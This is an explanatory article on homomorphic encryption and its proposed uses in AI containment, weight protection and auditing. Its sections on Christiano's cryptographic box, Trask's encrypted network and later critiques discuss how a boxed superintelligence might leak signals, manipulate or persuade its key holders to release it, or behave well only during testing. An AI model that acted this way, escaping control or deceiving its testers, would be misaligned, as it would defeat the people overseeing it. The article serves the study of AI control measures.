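# Homomorphic encryption in AI auditing and model access

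## How a computer calculates on data it cannot read

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read. The computer adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result. The holder of the secret key decrypts that result and gets the answer that the same calculation would have given on the original data. Cryptographers conceived HE for cases such as a firm that wants to rent a computer without showing its records to the computer's owner. People who work on AI safety have since proposed using it to contain an AI that might be dangerous, to protect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model), and to let outsiders test a private model while both sides keep their secrets. Whether HE suits any of these uses depends on what it guarantees and how much computation it requires.

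Ordinary encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that looks random. It protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but it destroys the structure needed for arithmetic. Someone who wants the average of a thousand encrypted salaries has to decrypt them first, which lets the operator of the machine read them too.

### From a loan company's question to Gentry's scheme

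In *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms*, Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos (1978) imagined a small loan company that keeps its records on a rented computer but does not trust the technicians who run it. If the company encrypts the records, the technicians cannot read them, but the computer can no longer calculate the average loan or count the loans above $5,000. The company could buy its own computer, or retrieve the data and do the calculations at its office. It could persuade the computer's owner to modify the hardware so that the data is decrypted only briefly, inside the processor. Or it could find a special kind of encryption, which they called a privacy homomorphism, that lets the rented computer calculate directly on the encrypted records.

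Rivest and colleagues already had a partial example in the RSA cryptosystem, which was then new. RSA encrypts a number x by raising it to a fixed power e modulo a large number n. Since xᵉ · yᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, anyone can multiply two ciphertexts to get the ciphertext of the product. RSA has no equivalent method for addition. Rivest and colleagues offered four other schemes that could add, but Rivest said at the time that none of them satisfied him. Brickell and Yacobi later broke all four in *On Privacy Homomorphisms*, two of them from the ciphertexts alone.

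Cryptographers wanted a scheme that could add and multiply encrypted data any number of times. On single bits, addition modulo 2 is the logical operation XOR (1 if exactly one input is 1) and multiplication is AND (1 if both are), and these two operations are enough to build any fixed-length computation. Cryptographers call such a scheme fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Craig Gentry described the first one in his 2009 doctoral thesis at Stanford.

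*Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010), written for a wider audience, defines homomorphic encryption by adding a fourth procedure to the usual three, which generate keys, encrypt and decrypt. The fourth, Evaluate, takes a function f and ciphertexts of m₁, …, mₜ and produces a ciphertext that decrypts to f(m₁, …, mₜ). Gentry also requires that this ciphertext be no larger, and no harder to decrypt, than a newly encrypted one, however complicated f is. Without this requirement, the server could return the original ciphertexts with a description of f and leave the customer to decrypt them and compute f.

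### A toy version in whole numbers

Gentry's 2009 scheme used fairly advanced algebra. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers* (van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues, 2010) presents a version that needs only whole numbers, and a reader can follow it with a pocket calculator.

The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, pick random whole numbers q and r and compute

c = m + 2r + pq.

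Anyone who knows p can decrypt c by dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. The multiple of p drops out, leaving m + 2r. Since 2r is even, this remainder is odd exactly when m is 1. The small remainder is the ciphertext's noise. The scheme counts remainders from −p/2 to p/2.

Take p = 101 and encrypt the bit 1 twice, with different random choices:

- c₁ = 1 + 4 + 707 = 712
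- c₂ = 1 + 2 + 505 = 508

A server that holds 712 and 508, and has no idea what p is, can now calculate with them.

| The server computes | Ciphertext | Remainder modulo 101 | Decrypts to | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ + c₂ | 1,220 | 8 | 0 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| c₁ × c₂ | 361,696 | 15 | 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| c₁ × c₂ × c₁ | 257,527,552 | 75, which reads as −26 | 0 | 1 AND 1 AND 1 = 1 |

The sum and the product decrypt correctly, but the last line is wrong because the noise has grown too large. The two ciphertexts start with noise of 5 and 3. Adding them adds the noise, giving 8, and multiplying them multiplies it, giving 15. Multiplying by c₁ again raises it to 75, which is past p/2 = 50.5. The nearest multiple of 101 is now above the ciphertext, so the remainder is 75 − 101 = −26. The bit flips because −26 is even, while 75 is odd.

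Numbers this small give no security, since an attacker could try every possible p in an instant. For a security level λ, Gentry suggests noise of λ bits, a key p of λ² bits and a multiplier q of λ⁵ bits. With λ = 100, p is ten thousand bits long and the ciphertext of a single bit is about ten billion bits, more than a gigabyte. The larger key tolerates far more noise, enough to multiply roughly a hundred ciphertexts together, but the number of multiplications is still limited.

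The scheme's security depends entirely on the noise, even though the noise spoils long calculations. Without it, every ciphertext of 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers could be used to find the key. The method fails when the ciphertexts are only near-multiples of p, and no efficient replacement is known.

### Bootstrapping

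Decryption would solve the noise problem, because 361,696 decrypts to the bit 1, which could then be encrypted afresh with small noise. But the server must not have p. In 2009, Gentry proposed that the server carry out the decryption under encryption, a method called bootstrapping.

1. The owner of the data encrypts the bits of the secret key itself and gives the server the result. It becomes part of the evaluation keys, the public key material that a server needs to compute on ciphertexts and that does not let it decrypt them.
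2. The server calculates until the noise in some ciphertext c comes close to the limit.
3. The server takes the decryption procedure, written out as a circuit of additions and multiplications. This circuit has two inputs, the ciphertext c and the secret key. The server has c in the open, and the key only in the encrypted form from step 1.
4. The server runs that circuit homomorphically. Decrypting c would produce m, so running the decryption under encryption produces an encryption of m.

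Decryption rounds away the old noise. Running the circuit adds new noise, but the amount does not depend on how noisy c was. If the circuit is short enough that the new noise still allows at least one more addition or multiplication, the server can do that operation, bootstrap again, and repeat this indefinitely.

Gentry compares this to a jeweller who locks gold inside a glovebox so that workers can shape it without stealing it. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so the jeweller supplies a second glovebox with the first box's key locked inside. The worker puts the first box into the second, unlocks it there using the second box's gloves, and carries on working.

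The scheme must be able to run its own decryption before the noise grows too large, and the integer scheme described so far narrowly fails to do so. Its decryption divides c by p, which amounts to multiplying two very long numbers and takes too many multiplications in a row. Van Dijk and colleagues solve this by publishing a hint, a long list of fractions in which a small secret subset adds up to almost exactly 1/p. The server multiplies c by every fraction in advance, without encryption. Decryption then only has to add up a few of the results, which is short enough for the scheme to handle. Because the hint gives an attacker extra information, the scheme's security now also depends on the secret subset being hard to find.

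Step 1 also assumes that the owner can safely encrypt a key under that same key. Cryptographers call a scheme circular-secure if this is true. Gentry knew of no attack that exploits this step, but noted that circular security is hard to prove. Using a chain of different keys, each encrypted under the next, avoids the assumption but requires fixing the maximum length of the calculation beforehand.

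Decrypting a ciphertext is quick, but decrypting it under encryption, which is called bootstrapping, is slow. Every bit in the procedure becomes a large ciphertext, and every elementary step becomes an operation on large ciphertexts. In the original design, the server did this for every gate of the program it was running. Gentry estimated that one such decryption takes about λ¹⁰ steps in the integer scheme. Later schemes are far faster, but Kun (2024), a Google engineer who works on a compiler for encrypted programs, reports that bootstrapping still takes milliseconds in the fastest schemes and seconds to minutes in others. A gate-by-gate program on an ordinary processor ran at least a million times slower than the same program without encryption.

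### The families in use

The schemes that people use today differ mostly in what kind of number they encrypt and how they put up with noise.

BGV (2011) and BFV (2012), named after their inventors' initials, do exact arithmetic on integers. They can pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and add or multiply them all at once. Users mostly avoid bootstrapping by choosing parameters large enough that the noise never reaches the limit, which works if they know in advance how many multiplications the program will chain together. These schemes work poorly for comparisons such as "is x greater than y?", because a comparison is not naturally a sum of products.

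TFHE (Kun calls it CGGI) instead encrypts single bits or very small integers, up to about six bits, and bootstraps constantly, taking about 8 milliseconds each time by Kun's figures. During the bootstrap, it can also look up the encrypted value in a table without extra computation, which lets it apply any function of a small number. This makes it good at logic gates and comparisons, but poor at multiplying large numbers.

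CKKS, from 2017, encrypts real numbers and gives approximate answers. Ordinary decimal arithmetic on a computer already carries small rounding errors, and CKKS lets the encryption noise merge with them. A number that goes in as 3.5 may come out as 3.4999998. Neural networks can tolerate this error, though it would be unacceptable in a bank balance, and most encrypted neural networks use CKKS. These networks can still use only addition and multiplication, so activation functions such as the common ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, must be replaced by polynomials that approximate them.

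Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which are awkward in CKKS. CKKS works on long rows of numbers, so a matrix product needs special packing and many slow rotations of the encrypted rows (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026). *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Gentry and Lee, 2025) proposed a scheme that encrypts matrices directly and reduces an encrypted matrix product to four ordinary ones plus some key handling. *Efficient Bootstrapping in Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Matrix Arithmetic* (Crockett, Gentry and colleagues, 2026) added a bootstrapping method for that scheme. In its first implementation, the linear steps took 20% of bootstrapping time, compared with 55 to 72% in CKKS.

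### Why nobody can read the ciphertexts

None of these later families rests on near-multiples of a hidden number. Their security comes from a related puzzle called learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005 in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*. A survey by Regev, *The Learning with Errors Problem*, opens with a small instance. Find four whole numbers s₁ to s₄, given a list of equations such as

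14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8 (modulo 17),

where each right-hand side may be off by one. The solution is (0, 13, 9, 11), and in this equation it gives 7 where the list has 8. If the equations were exact, four or so of them would be enough, and the elimination method from school algebra would solve them quickly. That method works by adding and subtracting multiples of the equations, and each such step also adds up the errors, until nothing of the signal remains.

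The puzzle can be turned into an encryption scheme by using a list of numbers, s, as the secret key. To encrypt a message m, the key holder chooses a random list a of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. This sum is written a·s. The key holder then adds m and a little noise to it. The ciphertext consists of a and the resulting total. To decrypt it, the key holder recomputes a·s, subtracts it from the total, and rounds off the noise. Rounding recovers m because m is stored in the leading digits and the noise affects only the trailing ones. Anyone without the key would have to solve noisy equations to find s, which has 800 entries in Kun's example, compared with four in Regev's puzzle.

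Two kinds of evidence suggest that learning with errors is hard. First, despite attempts to find faster methods, the best known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the length of s. Second, a proof links the problem to older problems about lattices. A lattice is the regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a few starting vectors. A typical lattice problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector in the grid, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently in hundreds of dimensions, even with a quantum computer. Regev showed that a fast method for learning with errors would yield a fast quantum algorithm for approximate versions of such problems, including their worst cases. Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues later removed the need for a quantum computer in *Classical hardness of learning with errors*.

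In practice, BGV, BFV and CKKS use a variant that replaces the lists of numbers with polynomials, because it is much faster and allows the packing. The lattices behind this variant have extra symmetry. Regev knew of no way to exploit that symmetry, but left open whether it might make problems on these lattices easier to solve.

In July 2026, an Anthropic model found an attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice-based signature scheme. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (2026), the attack halves HAWK's effective key size by using a symmetry that earlier analysts had missed. HAWK relies on a different mathematical problem from homomorphic encryption, the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, and *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack does not carry over even to HAWK's close relative Falcon. The attack therefore does not obviously weaken homomorphic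 encryption, but it does make it a little harder to argue that lattice cryptography is secure because experts have looked for attacks for years and found none.

### Programs that cannot look at their own data

Rivest and colleagues noticed in 1978 that comparisons can expose encrypted data. If the technicians can encrypt numbers of their own choosing and have the machine check whether an encrypted loan is larger, they can find the loan's exact size by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. FHE prevents this because the result of each comparison is itself encrypted, so the machine that computes it cannot read it.

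A computer cannot choose which instructions to run based on a value it cannot read. An ordinary program that reaches "if b, then x, otherwise y" checks b and skips the branch it does not need. A program running on encrypted data has to compute both x and y and combine them as b·x + (1 − b)·y, which equals x when b is 1 and y when b is 0. Loops have to run to their maximum length every time, because stopping early would reveal that the work had finished. A search has to process every record because, as Gentry explains, skipping half of a customer's files would reveal to the server that the answer was not in them. The length of the answer also has to be fixed in advance. The customer can give up some secrecy for speed, for example by telling the server which 1% of the files to search, which cuts the work by a factor of 100.

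### What the guarantee covers

Unless someone breaks the cryptography, the machine that runs the program gets no information about the inputs, the outputs or any intermediate values (Kun, 2026, *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*). This guarantee does not depend on the operator's honesty or the quality of the hardware.

Homomorphic encryption keeps the data confidential but does not guarantee that the result is correct. Suppose the owner of the ciphertexts 712 and 508 asks for their product and the server returns their sum. The owner decrypts a 0 instead of the correct 1 and cannot tell that anything went wrong. The server could also encrypt a bit of its choice under the public key and send that. The encryption does not by itself prove that the server ran the right program. Researchers are working on ways to attach such a proof, and the FHE.org 2025 Sofia conference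 had two talks on the subject.

Homomorphic encryption does not limit what the decrypted answer reveals. *Structured Transparency*, a lesson from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, gives the example of a survey of 1,000 students whose average age is 27. When the survey is repeated without one student, the average is 26.98. Even if encryption hid every age throughout, subtracting one total from the other shows that the missing student is about 47.

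Li and Micciancio showed that someone who sees decrypted CKKS results alongside their ciphertexts can often recover the secret key, and they did this against the major open-source libraries. The approximate result still contains the noise, so that person can subtract it and is left with exact equations, which are easy to solve. The main remedies are adding fresh noise or rounding before release, as OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes. Zama, the company behind a leading TFHE toolkit, likewise warns that its standard settings assume the key holder shares no decrypted results with third parties. An auditor who publishes findings, or just passes them to the other side, would break that assumption.

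The basic definition of homomorphic encryption protects the customer's data from the server but does not protect the server's program from the customer. A returned ciphertext may carry traces of how the server computed it. A scheme has what Van Dijk and colleagues call circuit privacy if the ciphertext reveals nothing about the program except the value of the answer, even to someone with the secret key. A company that runs its own model on an outsider's encrypted questions would want this property.

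Other techniques can do some of the same things. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can attest to which software it is running. It is much like the altered processor that the loan company might have asked for in 1978. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for example that a server ran the program it was supposed to run, without revealing anything else.

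## Proposals to encrypt the AI and to control what others learn

A program is data to the interpreter that runs it, so homomorphic encryption can hide a program as well as the records it works on. A computer's operator can run an encrypted AI without learning what it is computing, and the AI cannot send the operator a signal.

Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using homomorphic encryption to confine an AI that might be dangerous. He posted the idea on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, and described himself in the comments as a cryptographer, not an AI researcher. He imagined a self-improving AI called Hal. Nobody can show that Hal is "friendly", the forum's term for an AI whose goals are safe for people, but Hal is clever enough to design an AI that is. Even if Hal were locked in an isolated computer and nothing were accepted from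 it except a finished design, the computer would give off heat and radio waves, and Christiano thought it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with those.

### How the box works

1. The experimenters encrypt Hal's code, and whatever data about the world Hal needs, under a public key. They keep the secret key away from the machine.
2. The machine runs a readable interpreter, for example one for the programming language LISP, on the encrypted code. Everything Hal computes stays encrypted.
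3. After some time the experimenters destroy Hal and keep only its encrypted output, a string of an agreed length.
4. A checking program, also running under encryption, tests whether that string is the code of a certifiably friendly AI. The experimenters decrypt the one-bit result.
5. If the bit is 0, they stop. If it is 1, they run the new AI, still under encryption, and decrypt only the message it produces.

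The experimenters hold the key and use it to decrypt a single bit. If an AI has passed the test, they then decrypt one message from it.

Christiano argued by contradiction that Hal cannot get out. Suppose Hal could make the machine do something noticeable, such as hum at a certain pitch. A listener could then tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, which would mean the encryption was broken. One commenter suggested that Hal might send Morse code by pausing the computation. Christiano replied that an encrypted program has no way to pause, because the machine's steps cannot depend on what the program is computing. He added that only the computers that encrypt and decrypt need protection against leaks, because the machine running Hal never holds the secret key.

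Another commenter asked whether Hal, if it knew the public key, could search for thoughts whose ciphertexts spell out a message. Christiano answered that encryption mixes in random numbers that Hal never sees, so Hal cannot predict the ciphertexts of its own thoughts.

### Who checks the checker

Christiano called the friendliness test, rather than the encryption, the weak point of his scheme. The test has to be automatic because Hal could manipulate a person who reads its output. It can reject good designs, but it must never pass a bad one, since a superintelligence would be searching for cases that fool it.

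Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubted that anyone would ever be in a position to use the box. People would have to be able to prove that an AI built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly AI themselves, and he thought this very unlikely. The proof methods he had in mind would preserve trusted programmers' good intentions as an AI modified itself. He expected that vetting a finished AI from an enemy would take much stronger methods. Another commenter compared the box to a space suit for horses, because nobody would need it by the time anyone could make it.

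Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and that Hal could be made to supply the proof. He also thought people were very unlikely to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. His first point reasonably answers the worry about finding proofs, but someone would still have to define "friendly" in a formal language, which Christiano admitted might be as hard as the original problem.

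He edited the post to rely on a more modest use. If a problem has one correct answer that a program can check, the experimenters can ask the AI for it and decrypt the answer only if it passes. If there are several correct answers, the AI gains a little influence by choosing among them. The checker can also reveal less than the full answer. For instance, it could reveal only whether the AI had found a very short program that predicts some given physical measurements. This version does not need a definition of friendliness.

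The experimenters are another weakness, because whoever has the key can decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano agreed this was a problem. He hoped to destroy the full key and keep a restricted one that decrypts only outputs that pass, which he thought was probably impossible on ordinary computers but possible on quantum ones. Years later he wrote that a newer technique, indistinguishability obfuscation, would suit the job better but be even slower. This technique scrambles a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. He added that he still thought the cryptography was fine but no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting.

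### What a box would cost

One commenter pointed out that a program must access every memory cell at every step to hide which one it is using. With 500 megabytes of memory, that alone would make the program 500 million times slower. Christiano estimated a slowdown by a factor of a couple of billion, assuming 2010 cryptography and dedicated hardware.

Christiano also gave a far more optimistic estimate in the thread. He guessed that homomorphic encryption would make large LISP programs run about 10 times slower on 20 times as many processors, which amounts to using 200 times the computing power. This assumed an efficient kind of homomorphic encryption that he only suspected people would eventually develop.

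*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* (2024), a later LessWrong post, argues that the idea is impractical because it takes too much computing power. Its author, who claims no expertise in cryptography, considers a broader scheme than Christiano's, in which the developer also encrypts the AI's training and testing, then decrypts the model if it passes and deletes it if it fails. The post puts the overhead of FHE at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. Even if breakthroughs cut this to 10, a company would have to use ten times as much computing power on the box as it now uses to make its models more capable. The author expects specialized chips to help only to a limited extent, because encryption multiplies the amount of data by at least a hundred.

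The post's formula is wrong because it has the required computation double with every extra step in the longest chain of operations. With bootstrapping, computation rises only roughly in proportion to the number of operations. The post's conclusion about training a leading model still holds without the formula, since even its lowest estimate is a thousandfold increase in computation.

Whoever holds the key decides whether a superintelligence comes out of the box, and the post's author thinks this could be as dangerous as having no box. One remedy is to split the key among several parties, so that a minimum number of them must agree before anything can be decrypted. The author would also add MPC, so that no single party sees the whole process, and estimates that this would make everything another hundred times slower.

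Fourteen years after Christiano's post, there was still no test for friendliness. A deceptive model could behave well during testing and then be decrypted. To rule this out, the later post turns to a scheme in which a verifier checks the AI against a written safety specification and a model of the world. The post assumes that the verifier, the specification and the world model exist.

None of this affects Christiano's argument that an encrypted AI cannot signal to the outside. It also does not rule out encrypting a small program whose answer is easy to check, where even a thousandfold slowdown might be tolerable.

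After finding a flaw in the quantum scheme chosen for an earlier attempt, Lysandre Terrisse dropped homomorphic encryption to try to avoid its slowdown. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) proposes running the AI by MPC on three computers instead. Each computer holds a random-looking share of every value, and no single share reveals anything, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Terrisse tested this on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that can in principle carry out any computation, and it ran only three times slower than normal.

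But all three shares sat in one Python program, so the test left out the time messages take to travel. Terrisse recommends keeping the computers at least a kilometre apart, in case the AI finds a way to leak shares from one to another. The computers have to exchange messages for each successive layer of AND gates, and light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so they can process at most about 300,000 layers a second. Terrisse suggests adding computers so that they need to communicate less often. The security also depends on the computers not pooling their shares, whereas Christiano's box needs only one machine, which doesn't have to be trusted.

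### Trask's encrypted network

Christiano never built his box. In *Building Safe A.I.* (2017), a tutorial with working code, Andrew Trask trained a very small neural network under encryption. He wanted a human with a key to control how an AI's intelligence was used, however intelligent the AI became.

He encrypted the network's weights and left the training data readable. The first network learned XOR. At each step, the program multiplied the encrypted weights by the inputs and added up the results. It then had to apply the sigmoid, a curve that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Trask replaced it with a polynomial, the first few terms of a series that approximates it:

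1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480.

The program compared the encrypted prediction with the right answer and used the encrypted error to correct the encrypted weights. The measures of the network's learning were also encrypted, so Trask had to decrypt them to follow its progress. He then trained a similar network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

Trask claimed that encrypting a network would protect it from theft and give the key holder control over it. The weights would be useless to a thief, so a company could train a valuable network on machines it did not trust. It could send the encrypted network to one customer to train on private data, take it back, encrypt it under a new key and send it to the next, without the customers giving up their data or the company giving up its network. The network's predictions would also be encrypted, so they could have no effect on the world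 until the key holder decrypted them. The key holder could decrypt one prediction at a time or release the whole network.

Protection against theft is only as good as the encryption, and Trask had chosen a weak scheme. It came from Zhou and Wornell, in *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications*, who gave up some generality for speed. The secret key is a matrix S, the message is a list of whole numbers x, and the ciphertext is a list c that satisfies

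Sc = wx + e (modulo q).

Here e is the noise and w is a large number, about a million, that makes the scaled message wx much larger than the noise. The key holder computes Sc, divides by w and rounds to recover the message x. To multiply the message by a matrix G, the server starts with the same ciphertext c, which already decrypts to Gx under the key GS. It then uses a published helper matrix to convert c into a ciphertext that decrypts to Gx under an ordinary key.

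*Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* (Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay, 2016), published the year before the tutorial, describes three attacks on this scheme. One recovers the whole secret key if the key holder can be persuaded to decrypt ciphertexts the attacker chooses. The attacker sends a list of zeros with a single w in it. Because of how the scheme builds S, the decrypted answer is a column of the key. With the sizes that Zhou and Wornell suggest, 128 such requests are enough. In Trask's design, the key holder decrypts predictions from an untrusted machine, so a thief who controlled the machine could pass off these lists as predictions. The thief would also have to see the decrypted values, as in Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS.

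A second attack exploits a flaw more particular to this scheme. As Bogos and colleagues set it out, encryption multiplies the message's binary digits by a public matrix and adds no fresh randomness. Someone who intercepts the same message encrypted for enough different people can therefore recover it with school algebra. Anyone can also test a guess at a message by encrypting the guess and comparing. Christiano's answer to the commenter who worried about Hal predicting its own ciphertexts relied on exactly the randomness that is missing here. (The third attack recovers a secret number from encryptions of that number plus various known amounts.)

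A better scheme would fix these problems, but no encryption can stop the AI from trying to persuade the key holder to release it. A commenter on LessWrong raised this objection to Trask's claim about control, arguing that a superintelligence could probably succeed. In Trask's method, the key holder reads the AI's predictions unchecked. Christiano put a checking program between the AI and the reader for this reason. The risk doesn't matter for a network that scores film reviews, but Trask offered the method as a way to control very intelligent systems.

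### Deciding who learns what

In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) address a broader problem, in which encryption is one tool among many. They ask how to allow the good uses of information that people want to share without the bad ones. They call this structured transparency, which means setting and enforcing rules for who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the total and nobody learns how a neighbour voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, because it can clear a bag without revealing what else is inside.

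Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a company's private chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The auditor has a set of test questions, and the company has the model. Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles that would all arise in this audit.

The copy problem is that people who receive information can do what they like with it. An auditor who receives the weights can keep them or pass them on, and a company that receives the auditor's questions can train the chatbot to do well on only those.

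The bundling problem is that it is hard to share one fact without sharing others. A bartender who needs to know that a customer is over 18 also sees the name and address on the driving licence, because a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing. Similarly, the public needs only a chatbot's failure rate, but a percentage from the company without supporting evidence would prove little.

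The two sides could give everything to a third party they both trust. This leads to the recursive oversight problem, in which the third party knows more than either side and someone has to oversee it.

Trask and colleagues break the solution into five components.

| Component | What it would mean in the chatbot audit | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The company runs the questions without reading them, and the auditor never gets the weights | Homomorphic encryption, MPC, secure enclaves and others |
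| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the published failure rate to the questions or the weights | Mainly differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to results |
| Input verification | The auditor can confirm that the model under test is the one the public uses | Digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Output verification | The auditor can confirm that the failure rate came from the agreed test | Checks on the computation, combined with input-privacy tools |
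| Flow governance | Neither side can change the test or reuse the material alone | MPC, with control split among several parties |

Homomorphic encryption appears only under input privacy. In the simplest arrangement, the auditor encrypts the questions and keeps the key, the company runs its model on the ciphertexts, and the auditor decrypts the answers. This hides the questions from the company and the weights from the auditor. Other tools are needed to stop the company from secretly substituting a more cautious model during the audit, and to stop the auditor from collecting enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

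Trask and colleagues are lukewarm about homomorphic encryption even for input privacy. They write that it needs heavy computation even for relatively simple flows of information, which would not include running a large chatbot. They say MPC needs less computation but more messages between the parties.

They also warn that these tools enforce whatever rules people give them. Someone could use perfectly private methods to learn how to manipulate the public. Similarly, a company that chose the audit questions could satisfy all five components while avoiding any question whose answer it did not want to know.

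The 2020 paper uses examples such as medical research, smart electricity meters and credit scores. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the framework directly to AI models. It adds an edit problem, in which someone who receives information cannot tell whether the sender altered it first. For example, a hospital that buys the chatbot after a good audit cannot tell whether the company has changed it since. The paper proposes a public registry of models and audits. The registry would come with cryptographic evidence that the model answering a user's questions is the one that passed, but homomorphic encryption does not provide that evidence.

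Homomorphic encryption fits better with another suggestion by Bluemke and colleagues. People tell chatbots private things, for example in therapy apps, but the company still has to check that the replies meet its safety guidelines. They want companies to be able to do this without reading the conversations, which requires input privacy.

A much simpler proposal for outside testing of advanced models is for the company to keep the model on its own servers and let researchers send it questions. The researchers never get a copy of the weights, and the company can withdraw access at any time. This protects the company without homomorphic encryption, but it doesn't protect the researchers, because the company can read every question they send.

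## What encryption costs when the program is a neural network

A company could already run the chatbot audit under encryption, but only slowly and on a small model. Bel-0, a system from the Belgian start-up Belfort, runs a model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and produces 1.7 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). Without encryption, a single older H100 gets about 132 tokens a second from the same model, according to *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The encrypted system is therefore nearly 80 times slower and uses more than 600 times as much GPU time per token. The models that auditors most want to test are much larger.

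### Where the time goes

Most of the recent measurements use Llama 3 8B or its successor Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta lets anyone download. Like other chatbots, Llama is a transformer. It represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers and passes the list through 32 layers. Each layer multiplies the list by several large matrices, compares the token with earlier ones in a step called attention, and applies a few nonlinear functions.

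In the chatbot audit, the company can leave its own weights unencrypted, and multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number takes less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts. Christiano's box would need the weights encrypted too, so it would take more computation than anything measured here.

Before the first layer, the model looks up each token's list of numbers in a table. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Themis, in which the user does this lookup and encrypts the result. This works for a public model, but a company with a secret model would have to either give the auditor the table, which is part of the weights, or do the lookup under encryption.

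The numbers then have to fit into ciphertexts. A CKKS ciphertext in these systems has 32,768 slots, so a 128-token prompt, which becomes about 524,000 numbers, fills 16 ciphertexts. But the model writes its answer one token at a time, and a token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of a ciphertext. Each operation still processes every slot, including the empty ones. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty slots with copies of the token's numbers, arranged so that one operation computes several parts of a matrix product.

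CKKS multiplies slot by slot, so a matrix product needs rotations to bring numbers from different slots together. The server usually works through the matrix one diagonal at a time. For example, suppose the matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the encrypted list is (5, 6). The server multiplies the diagonal (1, 4) by the list and gets (5, 24). It then rotates the list to (6, 5), multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and gets (12, 15). The sum is (17, 39), the correct product. A Llama matrix has thousands of diagonals. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, Yu and colleagues' arrangement needs 52 rotations, compared with 252 for a standard method.

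Even when the weights are unencrypted, the server must encode each diagonal as a polynomial before multiplying a ciphertext by it. When Fan and colleagues adapted THOR, a method designed for a smaller model, to Llama 3, preparing the weights took 28 of the 44 seconds needed for each layer's matrix products. A server could store the encoded weights instead, but Yu and colleagues put their size at hundreds of gigabytes for a model that normally takes up about 16 gigabytes. Themis arranges the numbers so that the same encoded weights can be used with many ciphertexts. This and other changes cut the time for a typical layer from 61 seconds to 11.

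Attention also needs softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It does this by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, and CKKS can do neither directly. A polynomial can imitate an exponential well over a short range, but attention scores vary widely. Fan and colleagues therefore divide the scores by a power of two, approximate softmax on the smaller scores, and then double the scale again as often as necessary, using the identity

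Softmax(2x)ᵢ = Softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ Softmax(x)ⱼ².

If the reduced scores give weights of 0.6 and 0.4, squaring them gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing these by their total gives 0.69 and 0.31, the correct weights for scores twice as large. Most layers need two doublings, and the last layer needs five. The division in each round requires another polynomial.

These polynomials are accurate only within a range that the designers fix in advance. Fan and colleagues measured the ranges on ordinary text and widened them by a factor of 1.2, but they say this does not guarantee that every input will stay inside. Outside its range, a polynomial can produce enormous values, and the company would not see this because the values are encrypted. This is a greater concern for auditors than for ordinary users, because auditors send strange prompts on purpose.

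The polynomial approximations do little harm on ordinary text. In a test without encryption on eight short samples, they raised Llama's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79. The paper has a placeholder where the figure for the encrypted run should be.

These multiplications use up the ciphertexts' tolerance for noise, so the server has to bootstrap in every layer. In Yu and colleagues' system, bootstrapping takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds per layer for each new token. In Themis, which processes a whole prompt at once, it takes 2.3 of 11.1 seconds.

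After the last layer, the model has a score for each of the more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary and must choose one token. Finding the highest score requires comparisons, which CKKS does badly. The server could send the encrypted scores back for the auditor to choose from, but that would give the auditor more than 100,000 scores from the company's model for every token of the answer. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that Bel-0 makes the choice under encryption.

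### From handwritten digits to a chatbot

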